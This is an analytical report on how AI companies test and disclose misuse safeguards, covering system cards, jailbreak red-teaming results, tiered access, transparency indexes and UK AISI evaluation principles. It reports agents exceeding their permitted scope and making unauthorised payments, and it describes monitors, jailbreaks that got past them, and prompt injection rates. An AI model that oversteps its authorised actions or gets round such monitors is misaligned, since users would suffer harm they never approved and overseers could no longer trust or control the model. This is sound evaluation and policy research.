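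Developers did not have to use the field at first. OpenAI said it would recommend the field after repeated harmful requests and might revoke a developer's access if they refused to use it. It also said it might hold back an answer until the monitor had checked it, or run the monitor while the model was still writing and interrupt if necessary. In the second case, a user could presumably read part of a harmful answer before the interruption. Because OpenAI said it "may" take many of these steps, a reader can't tell which checks apply to a given request.

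Protection also varied by model. OpenAI ran the two-stage monitoring on all traffic to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, but did not list the faster gpt-5-main or the small "nano" model as covered. It reused the monitors from ChatGPT agent and did not test them again. The earlier scores may still apply, since the monitors classify text whatever its source. However, developers using the API can add their own instructions to every prompt, which ChatGPT agent did not allow at launch.

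OpenAI had 19 red-teamers with doctorates in biological fields test the API. They worked for about 380 hours in total and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that only three contained specific information useful for a weapon, or about one for every 127 hours of work, and says its monitor would have blocked all three.

In another campaign, on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, participants made 28,367 attempts to get the model to comply with harmful requests, and 277 (0.98%) succeeded. But the successes fell into six groups of similar jailbreaks, and an attacker needs only one jailbreak that keeps working. OpenAI checked ten examples from each group and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and that its graders had wrongly counted the other two as harmful. The case for GPT-5 therefore depended heavily on the monitor.

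OpenAI disclosed that the AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that also got past the monitor, and argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many alerts and lost their account. It reported that the Institute's jailbreaks got past the model's own refusals without making the model less capable. It did not report how long the Institute needed, which would have been more informative about the safeguards than the 0.98% figure. OpenAI added a section on another subject to the card in April 2026, but the card still describes the jailbreak that got past the monitor as "being patched".

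### Google's missing results

Google DeepMind described its attacker only as "a low-resourced actor". Its threshold was a model that substantially increases such an actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Its experts had identified the difficult steps in an attack. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, the company argued that an attacker would need many interactions with the model over a long period, so its safeguards would have many chances to intervene.

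In the card, Google calls its main safeguards "model-level and system-level interventions". Stein-Perlman was right that Google did not say whether classifiers block dangerous answers. The closest it came was including "safety filtering" in a general list of measures. Google did say that an automated system searched past conversations for misuse, that people including weapons experts reviewed what it flagged, and that the company could disable the accounts of serious offenders. It also limited how many requests a user could make.

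Google published no evidence that these measures worked. Red-teamers tried jailbreaks, but the company did not report how many testers there were, how many hours they spent or how many attempts succeeded. It released the model based on "an internal safety case", which its own Responsibility and Safety Council had reviewed.

The same card covers capabilities at length. Google had eight internal and seven external experts judge how much the model would help an attacker, and it plotted scores on several biology and chemistry tests. It also published results from automated tests of ordinary content safety, but only as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For example, the model did 9.9% worse at following instructions while remaining safe. Google counts refusals of harmless requests as part of this loss but doesn't report how often they happened.

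Google had a reason to keep the steps of an attack secret, since publishing them could help an attacker. The number of hours its red-teamers worked seems much less likely to help one, and OpenAI published such figures within a week.

### xAI's filters

xAI described only one kind of misuser, a terrorist group, in a one-sentence example. It was more precise about who might steal the model. According to Stein-Perlman, xAI claimed that its security would stop "a motivated non-state actor" from doing so, which he found very implausible.

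xAI did report separate results for its chat product and its API, which neither of the other companies did. It collected thousands of requests that showed clear criminal intent, translated them into several languages, and had another model grade the answers. Both versions of Grok 4 answered 0.00 of the plain requests. With jailbreaks added, the rates ranged from 0.00 to 0.01.

A rate reported as 0.00 could still mean that the model answered nine requests in a set of 2,000. The requests covered many kinds of crime, but xAI gave no separate rate for biology and did not name the jailbreaks it used. Under xAI's policy, Grok should decline requests with clear harmful intent, so the test used the kind of request that Grok was most likely to decline.

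The same table shows a weaker result on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks with tools. The API version complied 14% of the time without a jailbreak.

Stein-Perlman's complaint about the filters is only partly right. xAI gave a rough definition of them, calling them "model-based" and saying they reject requests about biological and chemical weapons, among other things, in all its products. He was right that xAI published nothing about their accuracy, and it also gave no false-positive rate. He reported that Grok 4 would answer direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent, although he allowed that xAI might have chosen narrow safeguards that worked well within their limits.

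Three months later, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported that the company had trained its filters on a mix of artificial and real conversations and had used Grok itself to apply attacks. The card also disclosed that the refusal test, carried over from Grok 4, used single requests, so it did not cover an attacker who builds up to a dangerous question over several messages.

Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its cloud customers, ran its own tests. It reports on its model catalogue page *Grok 4* that the model scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks than other models it had evaluated for the same service.

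### A jailbreak score without an attacker

In May 2025, two months before the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI started the *Safety Evaluations Hub*, a public page of test results. It covers harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and whether a model follows the right instructions when they conflict. The jailbreak tests use both StrongReject, an academic benchmark of common attacks from published research, and a collection of prompts from human red-teamers.

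Scores depended heavily on which set was used. eWeek reported that OpenAI's models scored between 0.23 and 0.85 on one set and between 0.90 and 1.00 on the other, where 1 is a perfect score. If the score is the share of safe answers, as in OpenAI's system cards, the weakest model failed 77% of the time on the harder set and at most 10% of the time on the easier one.

Neither range describes an attacker, and the scores don't reflect how much effort each attack took. A person with a search engine could copy published attacks in minutes, while a red-teamer might have spent days on a prompt. The prompts are also fixed, like those in Anthropic's automated tests.

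Scores reported under the same benchmark name may not come from the same test. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports scores of 0.97 and 0.96 on StrongReject, and 1 and 0.99 on the human prompts. In the GPT-5 card, GPT-4o scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on StrongReject, depending on the topic. The hub also included GPT-4o, but no StrongReject score there was above 0.85. OpenAI may have improved the model in the meantime or changed the test. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI says it inserts known jailbreaks into prompts from its own refusal test, so "StrongReject" could refer to many versions of the test.

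### The cards since then

OpenAI's flagship is now GPT-6 Astra, which it offers with different safeguards to different users. Google has moved some of its safety reporting out of the model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) covers severe risks, including CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026) opens with the same stated aim as the Deep Think card, to cover "known limitations, mitigation approaches, and safety performance".

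xAI published a new risk framework in December 2025, in which xAI (2025) still calls the attacker simply a "bad actor" when it sets out its aims on misuse. Its cards now cover more kinds of risk. In 2025 the company did not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities, whereas xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, includes an assessment under the heading of CBRN. The later xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a chapter on biological and chemical "capabilities and safeguards". It includes the Virology Capabilities Test and WMDP, which test the model's knowledge and not its safeguards. FAR.AI has since tested the safeguards of Gemini and Grok models by attacking them.

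## One model released with several sets of safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, which runs with classifiers that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour), but Anthropic removes some of its safeguards and offers it only to selected partners.

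Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair says in its summary that the company's cybersecurity safeguards are extremely difficult to break, and that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons. The first claim is about Fable, and the second is about a version that few people can use. A journalist who applied either claim to "Anthropic's new model" would be wrong about one of the two products.

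Anthropic repeated the arrangement in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Their *System Card* (2026) presents them as one model "in two forms with different levels of safeguards". In the same week, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which has at least five configurations under one name.

### Fable and Mythos

Fable keeps the older classifiers against chemical and biological weapons and adds new ones for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and work that would speed up the development of frontier AI. When a new classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This is why Fable scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests.

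The handover limits what a Fable user can learn from Mythos's results. In its launch post, Anthropic reasons that Fable will be about as well aligned as Mythos (about as likely to behave as intended) because they are the same underlying model. That inference is fair for traits that come from the weights, such as a tendency to deceive, but not for anything that depends on the classifiers or for the requests that Opus 4.8 answers.

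Because the weights are the same, anyone who stole them would get the model without Fable's classifiers. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting access to the model's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by theft, though it doesn't believe such states are prioritising this.

Mythos 5 went first to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic calls them "vetted" in the card's introduction but doesn't explain there how it vets them. It was also setting up trusted access to Mythos's biological capabilities, a loose successor to the exemptions it gave vetted customers in 2025. Anthropic describes Mythos as having "relevant safeguards lifted". This wording doesn't make clear whether a company that joined Glasswing to find software flaws can also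 use the model without the biology classifiers, but the separate biology programme suggests that it can't.

A configuration can also change quickly. Two days after the release, Anthropic changed the safeguard on frontier AI development so that it also handed requests to an Opus model, and revised the card to match. Copies of the card from launch day therefore describe that safeguard incorrectly.

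### Astra's access tiers

Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its policy on severe risks. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, OpenAI said it would allow advanced cyber work first for a small group of alpha testers and then through its Daybreak Blue programme. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers include the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the companies.

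OpenAI described its vetting in August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The company verifies identities, restricts use to approved purposes, monitors accounts and requires legal attestations. From September, individual accounts also needed hardware security keys. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that individual members who don't switch on advanced account security get standard Astra.

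The table sets out the configurations in both companies' documents. "Dual-use" help is help that serves both legitimate and harmful work.

| Configuration | Who may use it, and how the company vets them | Safeguards | Results that describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | General public; no special vetting | Older weapons classifiers plus the new ones | Red-teaming of the cyber safeguards |
| Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners, then approved biology users; "vetted" | "relevant safeguards lifted" | Automated tests on novel biological weapons; alignment tests |
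| Astra, standard | General customers, in stages; no special vetting | Refusal training, misuse monitor, monitor for unauthorised actions | Low completion rates on advanced cyber tasks |
| Astra, higher-risk accounts | Users whom OpenAI judges risky | Broader refusals; monitors that read more context | A biology safety score of 0.977 |
| Astra, Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders; identity, account and legal checks | Fewer cyber refusals; monitoring stays on | High completion rates on defensive work; exploit tests in *Path to Astra* |
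| Astra, alpha testers | US government, defenders of infrastructure; vetting not described | Full access to cyber capabilities, according to Fortune | No separate completion rate |
| Astra, biology trusted access | Life-science organisations; institutional checks and review of the intended use | Some dual-use help allowed; highest-risk help still blocked | No separate safeguard result |

The tiers differ greatly in what they let users do. Standard Astra completed 2.4% of tasks requiring a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that demonstrates a security flaw, while Astra with Daybreak Blue completed 92%. On cyber red-teaming tasks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. The claim that "Astra won't write exploits" is therefore nearly true only of the standard version.

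OpenAI included these tasks to check whether its safeguards hinder useful defensive work, so the low figures also show how much help legitimate users lose. A security researcher without Daybreak Blue would not get most of this help. OpenAI said before the launch that it expected more friction than it ultimately wanted.

On a separate test of more advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5%. In August, OpenAI had reported that Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% on this test in its standard version and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further for security work and offered through another tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. "Daybreak access" could thus mean a completion rate of 2% or 95%, and part of that difference comes from the further training, not from switching safeguards off.

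OpenAI's descriptions of Daybreak Blue don't fully match. In August it wrote that this access "removes those guardrails", meaning the system-level checks on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Astra card, it says its trusted access programmes leave monitoring and some blocks in place. OpenAI may have changed the arrangement for Astra, or the August wording may have been too broad.

### Which version did the testers attack?

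Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak attempts, and this is the figure most likely to be quoted without its context. *Path to Astra* gives it as evidence of robustness against abuse. According to the system card, testers attacked the model directly, without the classifiers that OpenAI uses in production. The figure therefore measures one layer of the defence, and the standard product should block more attempts.

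The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 59%, needs more caution. Attack programs wrote the prompts specifically to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so Sol's low score partly reflects how OpenAI built the test. The results are better evidence about Astra itself, because half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data.

Removing safeguards makes sense when testing capability, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version, without harmlessness safeguards, for its red-teaming and its automated tests on known biological weapons. It didn't directly compare this version with the final Mythos 5, though it expected the two to have similar capabilities. These results measure capability, so they can't show how often the safeguards fail.

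The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several versions of Astra. One version with safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Publishing both figures lets readers weigh the stronger protection against the extra refusals of harmless requests, but OpenAI doesn't say whether this was the version the public uses. SecureBio had access to two versions with safeguards, and the card gives these results for only one.

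In OpenAI's own test of severe biology prompts, the model's responses alone scored 0.998 for safety. SecureBio's score of 82.9% with added safeguards is lower, but the two tests used different prompts and grading, so the difference doesn't show that the safeguards made Astra worse.

OpenAI attacked the model and its safeguards together in its automated red-teaming, one part of which used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours. The red-teaming found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI added countermeasures. Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks. They were told which stage of the safeguards had blocked their attempts, and they found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the companies' staff spent or which access tier was tested. GovAI, a research organisation, advises developers to report results for each configuration,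 which would make the tier clear.

### Access routes

In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, a request that triggers one of Fable's new classifiers goes to Opus automatically, and the app shows the user which model it used. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. If the monitor pauses a task, the user may be able to review what happened and let it continue.

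When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic's API blocks it by default and returns a reason, though developers can choose to send it to another model. App users get an answer from Opus instead. A tester who counted refusals could therefore get a higher rate through the API than in the app, even with the same questions and classifiers.

In OpenAI's Responses API for developers, a monitor can stop a task. Some requests have no lasting conversation identifier. The monitor still checks these and can send alerts, but it can't connect them into a complete record or pause the conversation automatically. OpenAI doesn't apply this monitor to Astra in the Chat Completions API, another developer interface, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there.

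OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company added this monitoring to "all tool-using inference" in Astra's external deployment. That statement is too broad if developers can use tools through Chat Completions with reasoning switched off, but the card doesn't specify whether they can. Chat Completions still has some monitoring despite the exception, because a separate misuse monitor scans all conversations for dangerous biological, chemical and cyber content.

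**Cloud resellers.** Anthropic's section on what happens when a classifier triggers doesn't cover partners' cloud services, and neither does the safeguards chapter of the Astra card. Readers can't learn from either whether a reseller runs the same classifiers, who receives the alerts or who can close an abusive customer's account. Anthropic also kept its 2025 documentation on partners confidential.

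**Fine-tuning** trains a finished model further on a customer's own examples. It changes the weights, so a refusal rate measured beforehand may no longer hold. The Astra card mentions fine-tuning as one reason its capability scores are a lower bound. In the card's safeguards chapter, OpenAI doesn't say whether customers can fine-tune Astra or which tests it would repeat if they did. Anthropic doesn't address fine-tuning in its section on Fable's new safeguards.

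Both companies describe in general terms who is eligible for trusted access, and OpenAI gives more detail about its checks. Neither account includes the number of approved users, although Anthropic published rough numbers for its biology exemptions in February.

A list of products can also miss access by staff and contractors, as Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats showed. OpenAI's Astra card covers the company's own employees. OpenAI restricted their access at first, encrypted the model's weights and monitored all use of the model with tools.

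### Text, code, images and actions

Most published safeguard tests grade text. Fable and Mythos produce only text, including program code, so Anthropic has no image outputs to test. OpenAI tested Astra with requests that combined text and images, and graded whether the responses were safe. Those tests do not cover images that a product might generate.

Code allows a stricter test than ordinary text because a tester can run it. OpenAI's red-teamers measured how useful jailbreaks were with ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Previously reported jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploit. This test gives better evidence than a grader's opinion that an answer looks dangerous, but it covers only the kinds of flaw in the benchmark.

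A filter can withhold a harmful answer before the user reads it, but it is too late once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions runs while Astra works, and the company acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. Harm can also come from a combination of steps that would each be acceptable alone, so grading one response at a time can miss it.

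A good score on text is therefore weak evidence of safety in tool use. Grok 4, for instance, did worse on AgentHarm's tool tasks than on xAI's plain requests. In OpenAI's cyber safety tests, two models ranked differently in chat and on agent tasks. On chat conversations, Astra scored 0.970, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.983, where 1 means safe. On the more realistic of two sets of agent tasks, Astra scored 0.997, above Sol's 0.985. Both differences are small.

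Agents also read material that their users didn't write, such as web pages and emails, which may contain instructions meant to hijack the agent. This attack is called prompt injection. Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards on 1,810 such attacks and estimated that 8.5% would succeed within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests in which the user asks for something harmful can't measure this risk, because the user may be the victim of a prompt injection. Anthropic likewise has separate tests for prompt injection and for malicious use of its coding agent.

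The software around a model can also affect how often it causes harm. In simulated office work, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended harm, such as an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of cases without the default instructions on when to ask for the user's approval, and in 8.0% with them. Astra's rate barely changed, from 3.4% to 3.0%.

In late September, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run Astra continuously and follow up on work by themselves, and repeated some of its safeguard tests on them. The misuse safeguards blocked 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity in dots and 85% in Codex. But when OpenAI increased the number of tasks between an agent's first and last assignments from five to ten, moderate violations of the agent's permitted scope rose from 8.6% to 19.7% of samples. Even a test of actions may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent behaves when it works all day, if the test ends after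 a few tasks.

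## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

System cards are hard to compare because each company decides what goes into its own. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores every company on the same indicators. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover how a company builds its main model, the model itself, and what happens once people use it. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

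Five of the index's 100 indicators form a category called model mitigations, and four of the five concern testing or describing safeguards. "Mitigation" is slightly broader than "safeguard" because it includes measures against risks such as misinformation, which can arise without anyone attacking the model.

### How the researchers score a company

The Foundation Model Transparency Index invited 23 companies to report on their flagship models, and seven did so, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled the reports from public documents. They also had an AI agent search for information, and it found material they had missed. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said its team was too busy.

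Two researchers then scored each indicator independently for each company. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The companies saw their draft scores and had a week to send a first reply. On average, they clarified or corrected about 19 indicators and gained almost 10 points. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a score therefore depends considerably on how much effort a company puts into the process.

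The scores apply to each company's flagship model as of May 2025. These were o3 for OpenAI and Grok 3 for xAI, so neither company's score reflects the cards for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 or Grok 4. The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with Google and with IBM, which scored highest. Wan and colleagues disclose this and write that it did not affect the results.

### The rules for the four indicators

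Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes a report on each company, such as the *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Each report explains what earns a point and gives a sample answer for each indicator and the scorers' reasons.

To earn the point for disclosing which mitigations exist, a company must publish a complete list of its "post-training mitigations", the measures it takes after a model's initial training to make harm less likely or less severe. The list can be very short. In the sample answer, the company names two methods of training a model on human examples and preferences and adds that it uses no others. The definition fits refusal training better than classifiers or account checks, but the scorers accepted an entry from Anthropic that included its classifiers.

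To earn a separate point, the company must match each mitigation to the main risk it addresses. Wan and colleagues argue that without this information, outsiders struggle to work out why a company added a mitigation or how to test whether it works.

The effectiveness indicator requires a company to report the results of risk tests from before and after it applied its mitigations. The sample answer uses HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. In this invented example, attacks aimed at bioweapons design succeed 62% of the time before the mitigations and 12% afterwards.

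To earn the reproducibility point, the company must release open-source code and prompts that let outsiders reproduce those results. The prompts can differ from the ones it uses internally. The category's fifth indicator covers protecting the model's weights from theft, which the AI Security Institute does not count as a safeguard.

A company can also earn any of these points by stating that it takes no such measures. Under the rules as written, a developer that disclosed that it had no safeguards and no protection against theft could score 100% on model mitigations, which is more than any company achieved. This is consistent for an index of transparency, but it means the percentage is not a measure of safety.

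### The results

| Companies | Lists mitigations | Matches them to risks | Reports their effect | Lets outsiders repeat the tests | Describes protection against theft | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 80% |
| AI21 Labs, Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | 60% |
| Google, Writer | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | 40% |
| DeepSeek | Yes | No | No | No | No | 20% |
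| Mistral | No | No | No | No | Yes | 20% |
| Alibaba, Meta, Midjourney, xAI | No | No | No | No | No | 0% |

Wan and colleagues name the companies that earned each of the first three points. Most of the entries on theft can be worked out by subtraction from the percentage scores. The category average is 37%, but without the theft indicator it drops to about 31%, and Mistral's score falls to zero. The 13 companies earned three of a possible 26 points on the two indicators about test results.

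Twelve of the 13 companies disclosed evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only four published risk evaluations when they released the model, and three reported the effect of their mitigations.

The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), gave ten developers an average of 26% on mitigations. The rise to 37% is weak evidence of progress because the later edition covered a different set of companies and kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. It also added the indicator on theft, which eight companies met. Meta's mitigations score fell from 60% to 0% over the same period, but the changed indicators make that comparison uncertain too.

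Bommasani and colleagues had also found that no developer published an outside assessment of how well its mitigations worked. The 2025 list has no separate indicator for this, but it has two on outside evaluation of a model's risks. One requires a company to name the evaluators and disclose the terms of the work, including who controls publication of the results, and any payment. Anthropic named its evaluators but did not disclose the terms, so it missed that point. Knowing the terms as well as the evaluators' names helps readers judge how independent a test was.

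### Why downstream mitigations score higher

In another category, downstream mitigations, companies averaged 75%, about twice their average for model mitigations. Seven companies, including Google, scored 100%. Meta, which scored zero on model mitigations, scored 80%. Taken alone, these scores might suggest that the industry is fairly open about its safeguards.

The five downstream indicators concern what a company provides or describes once the model is in use:

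- protections against attacks in the company's own products
- protections that it builds in or recommends for outside developers
- additional protections for business customers
- ways to detect content that the model generated
- guidance for developers on responsible use

None of these requires a test result. A company can earn the point for outside developers by offering them a filter, even if it doesn't publish how often the filter fails. Customers need much of this material to use the product, so companies have a commercial reason to provide it.

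The index awards points elsewhere for some other information about safeguards. For example, OpenAI earned a point for its bug bounty, but Anthropic did not because it had left out key terms of its programme. The 37% is therefore an incomplete measure of openness about safeguards, though it is the closest the index has to a complete one.

### What a point leaves out

A company can earn the full point for the indicator on effectiveness while disclosing little. The sample answer gives a success rate for each of five risks, before and after mitigation, and names the benchmark. It leaves most of the six questions applied to the system cards unanswered, including who the attacker is and which product the company tested.

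Anthropic's point illustrates the problem. Its entry cites a test in which Claude Opus 4, with the new safeguards on, responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke its rules. These were single requests, so the figure has the same limits as any bare refusal rate. The entry also cites before-and-after results for attacks on agents, and it lists the company's safeguards report as a source. But the most informative figures in that report, such as the 33 hours of red-teaming, don't compare performance before and after mitigation. A company that published only such figures might not earn the point.

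The scorers noted that Anthropic had no comparable results for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks. They still awarded the point because the results covered most of its mitigations. That seems reasonable when the only possible scores are one and zero, but the final table doesn't show the gap.

The index also scores each company on one flagship, which can hide differences between deployment configurations. Anthropic's entry, "Claude 4", covers both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but only Opus 4 had the stronger safeguards. The results for those safeguards therefore helped Anthropic earn a point that applies to both models.

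Every company's zero for reproducibility is also ambiguous. Anthropic said it keeps some tests private because publishing them could create safety risks, and because the questions might end up in training data and spoil later tests. Both are good reasons to withhold biology prompts. Under the rule, however, a company that ran no tests would get the same zero as Anthropic, and so would one that let a government institute repeat its tests in private.

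### The case for measuring disclosure anyway

Bommasani and colleagues argue that the public can't hold companies to account, and governments can't regulate them well, without basic information about their models. They compare foundation models to social media, where companies were secretive about how they moderated content and shared users' data, and the harm became clear only later. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* adds that businesses need this information to judge whether they can safely build on a model.

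Wan and colleagues argue that measuring transparency can change what companies do, and they have some evidence. An earlier study looked at 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including one to protect their models' weights. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were meeting that commitment. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their security measures, and Wan and colleagues attribute the better result partly to disclosures that companies made for the index. The two groups of companies differ, so the size of the effect is unclear, but it is plausible that companies disclose more about security when doing so raises their score.

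The researchers can also make a point harder to earn. In earlier editions, a company could get credit for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". The 2025 rule requires a list of the capabilities the company specifically trained for. A similar change to the effectiveness indicator could require the company to specify the attacker and the product tested.

Recent results suggest that this pressure has limits. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of invited companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years got lower scores, though stricter indicators probably explain some of the decline. Several companies declined to take part, and any company that expects a poor score can do the same. The researchers then have to find the information themselves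 or leave the company out.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades companies on safety as well as disclosure. Lee (2025), in *Mostly low grades for tech firms on AI safety efforts*, reported that the institute's highest grade in December 2025 was a C-plus, given to two companies in the San Francisco Bay Area, one of them Anthropic. This grade is consistent with Anthropic's 80% on model mitigations, because a company can disclose most of what the Stanford researchers look for and still have safeguards that a critic considers inadequate.

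The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concludes that even the best performers lack the "concrete safeguards" and independent oversight that such powerful systems demand. Anthropic and OpenAI had both deployed classifiers against biological misuse and had people attack them, so the conclusion is too strong if it means that these companies have no concrete safeguards. It is easier to defend as a judgement that those measures are not good enough. The institute also recommends that companies go beyond general statements about safety and produce safeguards backed by evidence.

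Unlike a count of disclosures, a letter grade conveys a judgement about quality. But readers can't tell from a C-plus alone whether a company lost marks for weak classifiers, a poorly specified attacker or something unrelated to misuse. The Stanford scores are easier to check, because anyone can compare a company's entry for an indicator with the scoring rule and dispute the result.

These editions of the two indexes predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 8 November 2025, and Stanford had chosen its models six months earlier. To score Astra under the 2025 method, the Stanford researchers would have to decide whether a test of the version for approved defenders counts as a disclosure about the version everyone else uses.

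## The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation principles

The AI Security Institute (AISI) asks developers to argue that their safeguards are good enough. This is harder than scoring well on a transparency index, because a company can earn every point on one and still have weak safeguards. AISI explained how to build the argument in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, published in February 2025 with a template for developers to fill in. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, followed this with their example safety case, in which a hypothetical developer goes through the whole argument and ends with a decision about release.

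Both documents are voluntary. The Institute consulted AI companies while drafting the principles, and hoped a shared format would help developers and outside testers work together.

### The five steps

The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve. It then lists the safeguards it plans to use in the deployed system, covering access, the system itself and maintenance. The Institute accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and that not everyone involved needs to see all of them. For example, a developer might explain to an outside tester how a classifier works but tell the public only that it exists.

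In the third step, the developer documents its evidence. The evidence could come from red-teaming all the safeguards together or one at a time, from running them on existing datasets, or from automated attacks. In 2025, for example, Anthropic tested on existing data by replaying old jailbreaks.

The fourth step is to plan regular reassessments, since people keep developing new jailbreaks. In the fifth, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient, and justifies that decision in writing.

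The template turns the principles into what the Institute calls "concrete and actionable questions". A developer that answered them would put its requirements, safeguards, evidence and plans in one place. Readers of the 2025 system cards had to collect these from different chapters and often found one missing. In the fifth step, the developer also commits to a conclusion that others can dispute, whereas a reporting checklist can end with a description of the tests.

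### From a usage policy to a requirement

The Institute suggests that companies derive requirements from the rules they already publish for users. Its example is the rule that "users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks", which becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. A company can publish the rule without building anything, whereas the requirement applies to its own product, and a test can show that the product doesn't meet it.

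It is still too broad to test, because "users" includes both teenagers and intelligence agencies. The Institute therefore recommends adding the attackers the developer has in mind and any assumptions it makes. A fuller version, with invented details, might read:

> Safeguards must prevent one person with $30,000, an ordinary API account and no professional security experience from getting the model to write a working exploit for an unknown flaw in widely used software, unless that person spends more than two weeks evading the safeguards. We assume that the attacker can find published jailbreaks and open new accounts, but has no trusted access and has not stolen the model. We do not claim to stop professional criminals or states.

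A red team can test safeguards against this invented requirement. It gets an ordinary account, the same budget and two weeks, and the safeguards fail if anyone produces an exploit that runs. But the requirement includes no justification for why withstanding two weeks of evasion attempts would be enough to keep the risk low, and a developer could choose that figure because its safeguards already meet it.

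### Outside review and redacted versions

The Institute wants third parties to gather evidence, for example by running a bug bounty, or to assess the developer's evidence. It also suggests sending the final justification to relevant third parties for criticism. These jobs need different people, because a red team that spends a month attacking a classifier may learn nothing about whether the threat model makes sense. A reviewer who reads the justification can question the threat model but may not be able to tell how hard the red team tried. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent reports a good deal of adversarial testing by outsiders, but no outside review of the argument as a whole.

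The Institute is more tentative about publication. It sees "value" in developers posting their justifications publicly, possibly with redactions, but its announcement sets no minimum for what a redacted version must keep. Anthropic's 2025 report came closest to following this recommendation, but it also illustrates the problem with having no minimum, because the company removed much of the threat model that connected its test results to its conclusion.

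### From red-team time to estimated risk

The fifth step does not specify how much evidence is enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the post that introduced the example safety case, describes this as choosing metrics for safeguards and setting thresholds on them for a given level of risk. Clymer and colleagues use the time it takes to evade the safeguards as the metric and derive the threshold from expected harm.

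The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that represent each stage of the route to harm. The team building the safeguards never sees the set, so it can't tune the safeguards to it. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer the requests, which they can take in any order, reword or split into parts. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as a model without safeguards gives. Red-teamers see their scores and can try again, up to once every five minutes.

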